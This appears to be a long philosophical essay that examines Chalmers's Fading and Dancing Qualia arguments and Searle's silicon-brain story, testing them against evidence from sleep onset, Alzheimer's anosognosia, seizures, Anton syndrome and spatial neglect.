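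On the other hand, Dennett's suggestion that a second consciousness might be doing the talking becomes easier to take seriously. The skull now contains two partly separate sets of processes, one in the neurons and one in the chips, and the chips can produce the patient's side of any conversation. A functional isomorph has only one set of processes, and nothing in it corresponds to a second, opposite train of thought.

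### What Searle would have to say about belief

If Searle wants the patient to notice even when functional organisation stays the same, he has to reject Chalmers's second premise, and he has some grounds for doing so. Chalmers writes that nothing in the physical system can correspond to the patient's amazement, but silicon has replaced neurons, and for Searle that is the kind of physical change that could affect a mind. He thinks that only systems capable of consciousness have any psychology at all, and that an unconscious belief counts as mental only because it could have been conscious. On this view, belief depends on the biology of the brain as much as pain does, so it is not arbitrary that the same pattern of activity comes with thoughts in neurons but not in silicon.

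This explains how the patient could lose thoughts, but not how new ones could arise. If the chips produce no mental states, each replacement should take something away from the patient's mind, perhaps colours first, then sounds, and eventually the ability to think about either. But amazement and the desire to cry out are new mental states, and neither the chips nor the surviving neurons, which are doing what they always did, seem able to produce them. Biological naturalism therefore gives us no reason to expect the patient to become horrified, though it does give us some reason to expect the patient's mind to grow emptier.

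The new thoughts would also have to match what was happening to the patient. In ordinary blindness, a person thinks "I'm going blind" because the usual signals stop arriving and the rest of the brain responds to their absence. In an isomorph the signals keep arriving, so if the patient still forms a true belief about the loss, something other than the brain's processing must explain why the belief matches the loss.

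Searle might say that the missing experience itself explains the patient's belief that he is blind. Mogensen lists him among the philosophers who think a conscious state is a single whole that comes before its parts, and a mind unified in this way might be expected to realise it was blind if it could hear the doctors but see nothing. This is probably Searle's best reply, since it explains why the patient's belief would be appropriate. But it requires the loss of experience to produce a new belief without changing how the brain works. Searle himself compares consciousness to the solidity of the pistons in a car engine, a higher-level feature that has effects, and the engine would run differently if its pistons lost that solidity.

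One kind of new belief would not need any new processing. Some philosophers think that a judgement about one's present experience contains that experience, so that its content is something like "I am experiencing *this*". If they are right, the judgement changes whenever the experience does, because "this" now refers to a dimmer experience. Chalmers's second premise would then be false as a claim about all beliefs. But someone with this kind of belief need not be like the patient Searle describes. They could correctly judge "I am experiencing *this*" at each stage of the surgery without ever comparing the stages, feeling amazed or wanting to warn the doctors.

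None of this shows that the version in which the patient notices the loss is contradictory for a functional isomorph, and Searle claimed only that his story is logically possible. A law that made silicon brains secretly horrified would be strange, but we can describe one. Searle's principle that consciousness and behaviour are independent depends only on the final stage, when the body goes on talking and no experience is left, so the patient need not notice the loss. He could therefore drop the silent protest and say that the patient's experience shrinks while the patient goes on judging that everything looks normal.

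## Whether experience could fade without being noticed

If the patient's experience fades unnoticed, there are no horrified thoughts whose origin needs explaining. But the patient is then badly wrong about what they are experiencing at that moment, which people usually know well. Chalmers thinks such a large mistake is very unlikely, and concludes that silicon chips probably would not remove experience at all, as long as they preserved the brain's functional organisation.

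### From a person to a silicon copy

He calls this argument Fading Qualia. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon functional isomorph of a conscious person could exist in the actual world and have no experience. Call it Robot.
2. We can then imagine a series of systems between the person and Robot. Each has slightly more silicon and slightly less neural tissue than the one before, and all of them have the same functional organisation.
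3. The person has rich experience and Robot has none, so somewhere along the series experience either vanishes suddenly or fades away.
4. It is very unlikely that experience would vanish suddenly, because a single neuron would have to make all the difference.
5. If experience faded, some system in the middle would be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly all of its own experience. This is also very unlikely.
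6. So it is very unlikely that Robot has no experience.

The first chip in the series needs tiny converters that turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. When another chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can communicate directly, so biochemistry remains only around the edges of the growing patches of silicon.

People often simplify this argument. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as an induction: replacing one neuron is too small a change to affect consciousness, so we can repeat the step until no neurons remain, and the final brain must be conscious. This kind of reasoning is notoriously unreliable. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so the same reasoning would prove that a single grain is a heap.

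Chalmers denies that he is arguing this way. He allows that experience might fade to nothing in tiny steps, in which case one neuron could separate a barely conscious system from an unconscious one. Mogensen points out that Chalmers says elsewhere that it would be odd if adding one element to a system could make it conscious. But Fading Qualia does not rely on that thought, because there Chalmers objects to what would be true of the systems halfway along.

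### Whether one neuron could switch experience off

Chalmers thinks a sudden loss of experience during gradual neuron replacement would require "brute discontinuities in the laws of nature unlike those we find anywhere else". Someone enjoying the colour and noise of a basketball game would lose all of that experience when a surgeon replaced one more neuron with a chip. The surgeon could then swap the neuron and its chip back and forth, making a whole field of experience blink on and off. Any particular point for the loss, such as when half the neurons had gone, would be arbitrary. If the surgeon replaced parts of neurons instead of whole ones, a few molecules would make the difference.

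Experience blinking on and off is less strange than it sounds. Mogensen notes that some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. We would not notice the gaps, because we would not be experiencing anything during them. The case against sudden loss therefore depends mainly on the claims about arbitrariness and discontinuity.

Aides objects to the claim about discontinuity in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, using the example of a vase hanging from a rope that someone cuts one fibre at a time. At some point the rope breaks and the vase smashes. Chalmers had anticipated such examples. He accepts that a small change can have a large effect, but says that the underlying laws are still continuous, so there will be intermediate cases. For instance, the falling vase passes through every height between its hook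 and the floor. If experience behaved similarly, it would pass through faded stages before disappearing.

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, also argue that gradual causes can have abrupt effects. Mogensen describes their example. Let H be how vivid a person's experience is, and let L be a measure that goes down as the number of active neurons goes down. Suppose vividness changes over time according to the equation

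dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

For any fixed L, vividness settles at a level where the right-hand side is zero. This level is 1 when L is 0 and falls gradually to about 0.71 as L drops to −0.25. Below −0.25 the only such level is zero, so a tiny further drop in L makes experience collapse completely, even though the equation has no discontinuity.

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. He adds that H still passes through every value on its way to zero, and that the equation alone does not determine how long this takes. In this example vividness has dropped by nearly 30 per cent before the collapse, so the person would already be overstating it. A different equation might keep vividness almost level until the end. The person would then be seriously wrong only briefly, during the collapse, which is easier to accept than a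 lifetime of error.

Sudden loss is a better option for Chalmers's opponents than he suggests, because it need not break any continuous law. They would still have to explain why experience collapses when one particular neuron is replaced, even though the chip does exactly the same job.

### Joe at the basketball game

Experience might instead fade. Chalmers imagines a system halfway along the series, which he calls Joe. Joe is at a basketball game, exclaiming at the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, but he sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise, though he hears only a distant rumble, and his supposedly throbbing headache feels like the mildest twinge. He says he can see many subtly different shades of red, and his visual system does distinguish the wavelengths, but many of these shades look the same to him.

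These details are only illustrations. The blog post *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* points out that seeing pink is more naturally thought of as a different experience from seeing red than as a fainter version of it. Chalmers admits that experience could probably fade in ways we cannot imagine. His argument only requires that experience lose its brightness and finer distinctions before it disappears, since otherwise the loss would be sudden.

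Chalmers does not claim that people are never wrong about their experience. What he finds implausible is a subject who meets all of the following conditions:

- Joe is conscious. Robot makes the same false claims, but this bothers Chalmers less because, in a sense, nobody is there to be wrong.
- Joe is rational and attentive. He holds a sensible conversation and draws reasonable conclusions, unlike patients who deny that they are blind, whose belief-forming mechanisms Chalmers considers impaired.
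- Joe's brain functions normally. When someone dozes off, experience fades too, but so does the brain's functioning.
- Joe is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing, and he has no way of finding out.

Chalmers thinks a case like Joe's would mean that consciousness and cognition could be mismatched to a degree we have never seen. He says that in every familiar case, conscious beings can generally judge their own experiences accurately when they are not distracted or irrational.

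Ned Block disputes the claim that Joe's brain functions normally. Block argues, in a 2023 book that Mogensen discusses, that Joe's introspection misses its target completely, which we would naturally call a malfunction. Chalmers answers that Joe's processes work as well as the original person's, because the two are functional isomorphs. Block replies that this begs the question, since it assumes that functional organisation settles whether anything is wrong with Joe. Mogensen finds this complaint understandable, but he still thinks it is obvious that something bizarre is happening to Joe, and he would not be surprised if somebody repaired the argument.

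Block's complaint about the word "normally" seems right, but Joe's error is still remarkable without that word. We can call Joe's introspection faulty and still find it hard to believe that someone so lucid could be so mistaken. Whether we *should* depends on how much we can learn about Joe from ordinary people, whose brains contain no silicon, and critics of the argument dispute this too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that Joe might not be mistaken. Joe's experience would have exactly the same quality as the original person's, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when fewer people are in pain. Joe would then be right about how bright the uniforms look. Mogensen replies that this does not settle what happens at the end of the series. If every reduction leaves the quality of experience unchanged, Robot is conscious after all, but if the last reduction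 removes the experience, it vanishes suddenly. Mogensen proposes that Joe's consciousness might be indeterminate rather than faint.

### What kind of impossibility this is

Chalmers offers Fading Qualia as an argument about what is plausible in the actual world, and grants that Joe may be logically possible. An opponent can accept Joe and still hold that silicon isomorphs lack experience, but Chalmers thinks this commits them to something less plausible than most people expect. He compares the case to Schrödinger's cat, an imaginary cat that some readings of quantum mechanics seem to leave both alive and dead. The example does not prove any reading right or wrong, but it shows what we would have to believe to accept each one.

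Even if Joe's case turned out to be contradictory, organisational invariance would not become a truth of logic. We would know that if one system has an experience, every system with the same organisation has it too. But we know that brains have experiences only because we have them ourselves, and logic does not seem to guarantee that they do. Chalmers calls his conclusion nonreductive functionalism because it does not require experience to be reducible to functional organisation.

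The argument compares how implausible the alternatives are, so the implausibility of its own conclusion matters too. Chalmers accepts that the same reasoning applies if we replace neurons with tiny people who pass signals to one another. These people could gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of the state of each part, until one person did all the work. The brain's causal pattern would then exist only among marks on paper. Chalmers says the system would still have the original experiences, though the person doing the work would not. Someone who finds this harder to believe than Joe's mistake has a reason to accept that a case like Joe's is possible.

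Some philosophers keep the principle but limit which systems it covers. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a version in which the organisation must belong to the system itself, not just to an observer's interpretation of it.

Other theories of consciousness appear to imply that a case like Joe's is possible. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and defended by Christof Koch, holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. On this theory, a conventional computer simulating a brain would have little or no consciousness, however accurate the simulation. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) tests the theory with a case in which tiny robots replace neurons and exchange signals with a software simulation. Tononi and Koch's view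 implies that the subject's consciousness would gradually fade while the subject continued to insist that it was conscious.

*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) likewise says that integrated information theory has to allow for fading qualia, and counts the resulting split between experience and cognition as a problem for the theory. How serious the problem is depends on the other evidence for the theory. If that evidence were strong, it could give us reason to believe that a case like Joe's is possible, and Chalmers's argument would then show only that this is surprising.

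### Dancing Qualia

The Fading Qualia argument leaves open whether a silicon isomorph has the same experiences as the original person. Suppose the isomorph sees blue where the original sees red. Systems in the middle of the series might see something like purple, but unlike Joe, they could have experiences as intense, and see as many different shades, as they claim. Chalmers therefore uses a further argument, Dancing Qualia, against inverted experience.

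He compares the systems after 10 per cent of the brain has become silicon, after 20 per cent, and so on. Ten steps lead from a red experience to a blue one, and ten unnoticeable changes could not add up to so large a difference. At least two neighbouring systems must therefore have experiences so different that a person who had both would notice. These two systems differ by no more than a tenth of the brain.

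Suppose you are one of these systems and Bill is the other. You see an apple as red and Bill sees it as blue, and the only physical difference between you is that he has chips in a small region where you have neurons. A surgeon installs a copy of Bill's silicon circuit beside your neural one, with a switch between them. Until the surgeon flips the switch, the backup does nothing, and Chalmers says its presence makes no difference. Afterwards you are physically just like Bill, apart from some idle neural tissue, so you should see the apple as blue.

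Flipping the switch should therefore make the apple change colour without your noticing, even if you were staring at it. The same set-up can be used to argue against absent experience, with the apple changing from vivid to faint and back. Chalmers finds such an unnoticed change even harder to believe in than Joe's predicament, since the change is immediate and striking.

*An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* raises the quibble that a brain with a spare circuit has an extra part, so it is not strictly an isomorph of either original system. If experience depends on the brain as a whole, the extra part might matter. Chalmers suggests the surgeon could destroy the neural circuit when flipping the switch, which would leave a brain much like Bill's.

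The figure of one-tenth is a compromise. If the surgeon swapped half the brain, flipping the switch might create a new person, who would not be expected to notice a change. With smaller steps, a mild inversion might be spread across so many that no single step was noticeable. Even with ten steps, the argument could not rule out an inversion between dark red and a slightly darker red, because each step might be too small to see. But if colour experience depends mostly on a small part of the visual cortex, the surgeon could replace that part in one step and leave nearly all of the brain alone.

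Chalmers admits some further loopholes. A circuit that runs much faster or slower than the original cannot simply take its place. The switch also cannot change a person's past, so the argument does not rule out that someone born in the southern hemisphere sees green where a physically identical twin born in the north sees red. And experiences at the edge of vision might change while you are attending to something else. He finds all these possibilities too arbitrary to take seriously.

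### Whether it could be happening now

Chalmers extends the worry to ordinary brains. The molecules and atoms in our neurons constantly change while the neurons keep performing the same functions. Evolution would tend to preserve those functions, but there is no obvious reason it would preserve details that don't affect them. If experience can depend on such details, your experiences might be changing as you read this, and you would never notice. Chalmers thinks we dismiss this idea because we believe people can notice large changes in their own experience, a belief that anyone who accepts Dancing Qualia has given up.

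Biological naturalists can reasonably answer that experience depends on a property that neurons keep as their molecules are replaced, but that chips lack. Chalmers says that functional organisation is the only principled place to draw the line, whereas this answer draws it at that property. However, Searle does not know which property matters, so he cannot check that it stays constant. He also could not check by asking people whether their experiences have changed, because on his view they might not notice.

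Chalmers suggests that someone could in principle perform the experiment. He predicts that he would report seeing a constant shade of red, and says that this would not be proof but would be evidence "hard to seriously dispute". But the set-up guarantees this report whether or not his experience changes, so his opponents predict it too, and the result would give them no reason to change their minds. The argument therefore has to rest on our confidence, before the experiment, that such a change could not go unnoticed.

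Aides doubts that the set-up guarantees the report. If brains are partly random, the neural circuit and its silicon copy might drift into slightly different states. Switching between them could then produce a pattern that neither would produce alone, much as alternating frames from two nearly identical videos might produce a visible flicker. The subject might notice that, but the same thing would happen if the surgeon switched between two neural circuits that produced exactly the same colour experience. The subject would be noticing a mismatch in signals rather than a change from red to blue.

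### Whether anyone experiences the change

Van Heuveln and colleagues object, more basically, that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the system with the original visual cortex CarboBob and the system with the silicon one SiliBob. Flipping the switch disconnects CarboBob, who sees red, and connects SiliBob, who sees blue. The two experiences occur one after the other, but it does not follow that any system experiences a change from red to blue.

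They suggest that Chalmers makes the change sound more obvious than it is by writing about what "I" see before and after, and by describing colours dancing before an inner eye. This wording encourages us to picture a small observer in the unchanged part of the brain, watching whatever the visual cortex sends. But the visual cortex does part of the seeing. We could just as well say that two individuals take turns using one body, in which case neither would notice anything missing.

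Van Heuveln and colleagues think people can reasonably count individuals either by physical make-up or by functional organisation, so they do not insist that there are two individuals. They ask instead whether the newly connected system experiences any change. They argue that it does not, and reinforce the argument by imagining a machine that instantly replaces Bob's whole brain with a silicon copy and destroys the old one. They argue that the owner of a brand-new brain has no reason to be startled by the colours they experience.

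Chalmers replied that the argument needs only one subject whose experiences change. He agreed that the subject would not notice the change, since the set-up rules out noticing it. He had kept the replaced area small, and said it could be 5 per cent of the brain or less, so that the subject would plausibly remain the same person throughout. Replacing a small piece of someone's visual cortex does not seem enough to make them a different person.

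This is a good answer to the suggestion that two people are involved, and to the version in which the machine replaces the whole brain. It also largely answers the charge of confusion, because Chalmers's argument doesn't require the subject to experience the change *as* a change. He argued that it would be incredible for someone's experience to change so much without their noticing.

But the result is easier to believe if, as van Heuveln and colleagues argue, Bob's memory of the apple's colour changes along with the colour he sees. He would then be right about his present experience and wrong only about the colour he saw a moment ago, which is a much smaller failure than Joe's.

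Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now, so we cannot explain his mistake by saying that the surgery altered his memory. It also doesn't matter whether he is the same person he was before the surgery. This is a good reason to prefer Fading Qualia to Dancing Qualia. Chalmers preferred Dancing Qualia in the 1990s, but according to Mogensen, he had changed his mind by 2010 and now regards Fading Qualia as the stronger argument.

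## How fading in sleep, Alzheimer's disease and seizures differs

Experience also fades in ordinary life, most obviously when people fall asleep. Chalmers distinguishes this from Joe's case because the brain's functioning fades as well, and he says the same about the series of ancestors from people back to trilobites. Dogs, for example, have a less rich experience of colour than we do, but their visual systems also distinguish fewer colours. A drowsy person does not normally believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Chalmers allows that someone who has started to dream might believe this, but then they very likely are having intense experiences.

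Joe's defenders therefore cannot cite sleep as a familiar example of what they have in mind, but sleep does not count against them either. Falling asleep changes the activity of neurons and leaves their material much as it was, whereas the surgeons change the material and keep the pattern of activity. We can learn from sleep that experience changes when the same neurons behave differently, but not what would happen if silicon behaved as neurons do.

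### Falling asleep

Researchers can measure the abilities people lose as they fall asleep. To do this without keeping people awake, Prerau, Hartnack and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking the Sleep Onset Process*, asked volunteers to squeeze a small gel-filled ball whenever they breathed in and release it when they breathed out. Sensors recorded the squeezes and the brain's electrical activity (the EEG). Over 16 nights with nine people, the squeezes became weaker and eventually stopped. A model in which wakefulness declined gradually fitted the results better than one in which people switched from awake to asleep at a single moment.

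Other abilities change as well. In *Losing the left side of the world*, people had to say whether a tone came from the left or the right. As they became drowsy, their attention shifted to the right and the pattern of their mistakes changed. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, volunteers napped while holding a bottle. Slow brain activity increased about 24 seconds before the bottle fell, even in people whose EEG had shown no brief lapses into sleep.

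Recent work suggests that brain activity passes a tipping point on the way to sleep. In *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025) calculated about fifty features of the EEG every few seconds, such as the strength of particular rhythms. They treated each set of values as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and measured its distance from the person's values in early sleep. In recordings from 1,011 people, the average distance stayed fairly steady until about ten minutes before sleep began, then fell steeply in the last few minutes. The curve closely matched a fold bifurcation, in which conditions change slowly until a system can no longer stay in its present state and suddenly shifts to another. The tipping point came about four and a half minutes before sleep. A second group of 36 people, recorded over 267 nights, showed the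 same pattern.

This conflicts less with the squeezing experiment than it seems to, since a drop over several minutes is not instantaneous. Li and colleagues also did not test their model against alternatives. Their result does show that a smooth process in the brain could plausibly end in a rapid collapse, as Sebastián and Martínez supposed when they defended the sudden loss of experience. But the collapse here is in brain activity, and nobody asked the sleepers what they were experiencing, so the result does not support the idea that experience could collapse while brain activity stayed the same.

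For *EEG Microstate Dynamics Associated with Dream-Like Experiences During the Transition to Sleep* (2022), Diezig, Denzer and colleagues recorded the EEG of 45 people who lay in a reclining chair with their eyes closed and were free to fall asleep. A tone interrupted them 348 times in total, and each time they described what had just been going through their minds. They reported an experience 297 times (85 per cent) and no experience 15 times (about 4 per cent). Another 29 times, they thought they had experienced something but could not recall it.

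The volunteers also rated how much control they had over their thoughts, whether they had known they were in a laboratory, and whether they had realised that their experiences were not real. The sleepier they said they had been, the less control and insight they tended to report. Diezig and colleagues conclude that people lose reflective awareness, the ability to control and assess their experience, before they lose experience itself.

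Someone falling asleep may see vivid images while losing the ability to judge them properly. This is almost the reverse of Joe's case, in which his experiences fade while the processing behind his judgements works as before.

In deeper sleep, reports of no experience become common. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* gives figures of 58 per cent of awakenings from stage N2, a fairly light stage, and 77 per cent from N3, the deepest. But experience does not simply dim as sleep deepens. Paris Brain Institute's *Dreaming while awake* (2026) describes a study of 92 practised nappers by Nicolas Decat and colleagues. The nappers' reports fell into four groups: fleeting recollections, awareness of the surroundings, bizarre images and deliberate thoughts. All four occurred in wakefulness, at sleep onset and in light sleep. One participant who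 was awake saw ants crawling on her body against a background of crossword puzzles, and another went through the next day's schedule while fully asleep. The bizarre experiences were still associated with weaker long-range connections between the frontal and occipital regions of the brain.

People are also bad at telling whether they have been asleep, which complicates Chalmers's remark about drowsiness. In *Multimodal assessment of sleep-wake perception in insomnia disorder*, Schneider, Fehér and colleagues (2025) woke 30 healthy sleepers after at least two minutes of stable non-REM sleep (stages N2 and N3) and asked whether they had just been awake or asleep. In 145 of 299 awakenings, the person said "awake", and people were on average as certain of this answer as they were when they said "asleep". An older experiment by Bonnet and Moore, recounted in *Looking back at a life in sleep research*,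 found that people recognised sleep sooner. Sounds became less likely to wake them after the first sleep spindle, a burst of brain activity typical of sleep, but it took another two to four minutes before at least half of them believed they had been asleep.

These sleepers were wrong about whether they were asleep, which is different from being wrong about how vivid their experience was. Someone whose mind was busy with thoughts might naturally conclude that they had been awake. When Schneider and colleagues combined the healthy sleepers with a group of insomnia patients, they also found more fast brain activity before the awakenings at which people said they had been awake. The finding weakens any general claim that people know what state they are in, but it is not a case in which experience changes while brain activity stays the same.

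### Alzheimer's disease

Many people with Alzheimer's disease do not notice their own decline, so the illness resembles Joe's case more closely than sleep does. But the decline they miss is mainly in memory, reasoning and practical skills. Someone who cannot remember breakfast may have enjoyed it as much as ever, and someone who can no longer follow an argument can still feel pain. Poor scores on tests of memory and reasoning are therefore weak evidence that experience itself is fading, especially while patients can still describe what they see and feel. It is harder to tell either way in the late stages, when patients may hardly speak.

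Doctors call this unawareness of one's own deficits anosognosia. *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* (2025) estimates that it affects between 20 and 80 per cent of people with Alzheimer's dementia. The range is wide partly because researchers measure anosognosia differently and study patients at different stages.

A clinician may simply judge how much insight a patient has. Another common method compares the patient's view with that of someone who knows them well. *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* (2021) describes a 30-item questionnaire about cognitive difficulties, everyday tasks, and changes in interests and mood. The patient and a relative or carer answer it separately, and anosognosia is suggested if the patient reports far fewer problems. Three studies that used the questionnaire found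 anosognosia in about 40 per cent of patients, while studies using other methods found it in as many as 91 per cent. Researchers can also ask patients how well they did on a memory test and compare the answer with the actual score, which avoids relying on a relative who may be mistaken.

None of these methods would detect anything wrong with Joe. If he and his wife filled in the questionnaire, his answers would match hers as well as they did before the operation. He would also be right about his score on the memory test, because his memory still works as well as before. Searle's horrified patient would pass too, because the voice the patient cannot control would give the usual answers. Anosognosia is detected through a gap between what patients believe and what others can observe, and in both silicon stories others would see no deficit.

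Anosognosia also has a cause in the brain that helps explain the error. *Modulating the default mode network with deep TMS* (2026) attributes it at least partly to a breakdown in people's ability to evaluate their own performance, and mentions a suspected link to the brain's self-monitoring processes. On this account, the disease damages both the patient's memory and the monitoring that would have revealed the damage. Chalmers could therefore set these patients aside, as he does people who deny that they are blind.

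That answer fits early Alzheimer's disease less well. Anosognosia can appear in mild cognitive impairment, before dementia, and some studies have found it in people with Alzheimer's mutations years before their symptoms begin. Someone at that stage may hold a sensible conversation and still be wrong about how well their mind works. But their abilities have usually not declined very far, so the mistake is fairly small. Joe's mistake is far larger, and nobody can point to a damaged process that would explain it.

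### Seizures and routine actions

Some epileptic seizures come closer to the last stage of Searle's story, in which the body carries on without any experience. In the chapter after the silicon brain story, Searle discusses three patients described by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield. One, a serious piano student, would pause slightly while practising, which his mother recognised as the start of an attack, and then go on playing with considerable dexterity. Another sometimes had an attack while walking home from work and continued to thread his way through the busy streets. The third would keep driving during an attack, though he might discover later that he had gone through one or more red lights.

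Searle takes these patients to have been totally unconscious, and asks why all behaviour could not be like theirs. He answers that they were doing things they had done many times before. The pianist's brain already contained pathways for the piece, and the walker's for the route, so each activity could continue to the end once it had started. Searle argues that the patients lacked the flexibility and creativity of normal conscious behaviour. He thinks consciousness improves even memorised routines by allowing finer discriminations, and the driver who went through red lights seems to illustrate this.

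The explanation fits the walker less well. Even if he had memorised his route, he could not have known where other pedestrians would be, so he must have been responding to new situations as he made his way through the crowd. Either an unconscious brain can be more flexible than Searle suggests, or this patient was not entirely unconscious.

These patients are also poor examples of what happens in Searle's silicon story because, as he describes them, they lose some flexibility, whereas the silicon patient answers the doctors' unexpected questions as well as ever. Penfield traced the walker's attacks to an electrical discharge that began in the temporal lobe, so the walker's brain was not working normally. Searle can still say that the seizures show some complicated behaviour continuing without experience, but his principle of independence requires that *all* of a person's normal behaviour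 could continue without it.

Even the more modest conclusion assumes that the patients were unconscious, which is difficult to establish afterwards. Penfield's walker might realise that he had had an attack because he could not remember part of the journey. But he would find the same gap whether he had experienced nothing or had seen the streets as usual and his brain had failed to store the memory, so he could not tell from the gap which had happened.

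Research on sleepwalking has begun to separate unconsciousness from forgetting. In *Sleepy Brains, Dreamy Minds*, researchers repeatedly woke people with sleepwalking and related disorders and recorded their EEGs. How conscious people had been, how cut off they were from their surroundings and how much they forgot varied widely between people and between episodes. Activity towards the back of the brain went with dream-like experiences, while activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, was linked to what people remembered. These findings make it risky to assume that someone who acts automatically and remembers nothing was unconscious, but they don't show what Penfield's patients experienced, because sleepwalking is not epilepsy.

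Testing people during an episode helps only up to a point, because someone who does not respond may still be having experiences. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues (2021) gave 39 healthy men one of two anaesthetics, increasing the dose until the men stopped responding to recorded sentences. They then roused the men while keeping the drug at the same level, and asked what they had experienced. In a separate experiment, they woke 37 of the men from sleep. Most of the men had experiences, such as dreams, while they were unresponsive. The interviewers needed a separate category for men who felt sure they had experienced something but could not recall any of it.

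The same doubt applies to a seizure patient who keeps walking but does not answer questions. He may have been conscious and forgotten it, in which case he is not an example of behaviour without experience. If he was unconscious, he is a limited example, and he or his family can usually find out later that something went wrong. Joe will never find such evidence, whether a missing stretch of his journey or a red light he failed to see.

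The table compares these cases with the two versions of the silicon story. In the version where the fading goes unnoticed, the chips are assumed to preserve the brain's functional organisation.

| Case | Experience | Abilities | Reports | Self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling asleep | Often vivid at first; absent in much of deep sleep | Responses weaken and stop | Most people interrupted early describe an experience | Control and insight decline; sleepers often think they were awake |
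| Alzheimer's disease with anosognosia | May persist; memory tests do not measure it | Memory and reasoning decline, and others can see this | Patients report fewer problems than their relatives do | Wrong about abilities, probably in part because self-monitoring is damaged |
| Seizure with routine actions | Apparently absent, but the patient may have forgotten it | Routines continue with less flexibility | Patients may describe a gap in memory afterwards | Unclear during the seizure; patients may later work out that they had one |
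| Noticed version | Shrinks to nothing | Outwardly unchanged | Unchanged, against the patient's will | Correct for as long as experience lasts |
| Unnoticed version | Shrinks to nothing | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, and therefore increasingly wrong |

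## People who lose part of their vision without noticing

Joe's mistake is hard to believe only if people normally notice when they lose a large part of their experience. Doctors can test this with vision, by mapping what someone can see and comparing that with what the person thinks they see. Patients with brain damage, patients with eye disease and healthy volunteers have all overlooked very large gaps in their vision. But people who overlook such gaps are not always mistaken about their experience, and some of them are less rational and attentive than Joe.

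### Blind people who believe they can see

Strokes that damage the visual cortex on both sides of the brain can leave a person blind even though their eyes are healthy. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* explains that their pupils may still respond to light. In rare cases the person denies being blind, which doctors call Anton syndrome. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, describe an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects but denied that she had lost her sight. She also gave invented accounts of her surroundings.

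If this woman had no visual experience, she was even more mistaken than Joe, who at least sees a faded pink. But she may have mistaken vivid mental images for sight. In that case she was having a visual experience, as she believed, but was wrong about its source. Chalmers says only that such patients probably have no visual experience.

He sets these patients aside because their belief-forming mechanisms are impaired. He says that "anything goes" with such people, and that they might just as well believe the moon is pink.

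Research on Anton syndrome partly supports this reply by suggesting that blindness alone does not produce the denial. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a 57-year-old man whose first strokes left him able to perceive only light. He did not deny this loss of vision, but five years later he suddenly lost his sight in both eyes and developed Anton syndrome.

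Two studies of brain damage found that unawareness of vision loss involves more than the visual system. Pini, Bisio and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*, found that Anton syndrome involves damage to the visual cortex on both sides and also disconnects frontal and parietal regions that help to control attention. *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia* (2023) analysed 267 sites of damage associated with weakness or vision loss, in people who were aware of the problem and people who were not. The sites associated with unawareness of either problem shared connections to the hippocampus and precuneus, which are involved in memory. The two studies emphasise different networks, and both inferred the broken connections from data on healthy brains rather than observing them directly.

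"Anything goes" is still an exaggeration. According to *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a patient may be unaware of one deficit and well aware of another, and anosognosia can occur without general cognitive impairment. Someone may therefore reason well about most things and be wrong about one loss. Chalmers can reply that the damage only has to affect the patient's judgements about sight. But if the fault can be that narrow, Joe's good sense in conversation does not show that his introspection is working. A better reason for treating him differently, as with Alzheimer's disease, is that brain damage helps to explain the patients' error but not Joe's.

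### Overlooking one side of space

People with spatial neglect fail to notice or respond to things on one side, usually the left, after damage to the opposite side of the brain. This can happen even when the basic visual pathways are intact. *From evidence to action*, a set of Italian clinical recommendations, estimates that neglect affects 38 per cent of patients with damage to the right hemisphere and 18 per cent of those with damage to the left. The proportion of patients with neglect falls from 45 per cent in the first week to 20 per cent after a year.

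*Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (Gainotti, 2023) describes an experiment by Mark and colleagues that shows how much neglect depends on attention. Patients had to cross out or erase every line on a page, and they started from the right. They missed more lines on the left when they crossed lines out than when they erased them, because the crossed-out lines stayed on the right and kept attracting their attention. Patients who overlook the left side of a page may therefore still be able to see some of what is there.

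Many of these patients know about their other problems but not about their neglect. Gainotti collected five studies that tested whether the same patients were aware of their paralysis or weakness and of their visual or spatial deficits. In one, 12 of 36 patients were unaware of their paralysis, but 28 of 32 were unaware of their visual deficits. In another, with 57 patients, ten were unaware of their neglect but aware of their weakness, and only two were the reverse.

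Gainotti also reports that all 17 neglect patients in a study by Ronchi and colleagues were unaware of their neglect. The summary of that study, *(Un)awareness of unilateral spatial neglect* (2014), is less sweeping. The researchers assessed the patients' awareness before and after each of several tasks, and compared them with 27 people without brain damage. The patients judged their performance fairly accurately when reading or doing complex visual and motor tasks, but overestimated it when marking the middle of a line or drawing from memory. So they had some awareness of their neglect, and how much depended on the task.

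Another reason neglect is weak evidence about Joe is that Chalmers limits his claim to people who are rational and paying attention, and neglect damages attention. It is unclear whether the patients have lost their experience of the left side or still have some experience there that they cannot attend to or report. Either way, they miss things that Joe, like a healthy person, would find.

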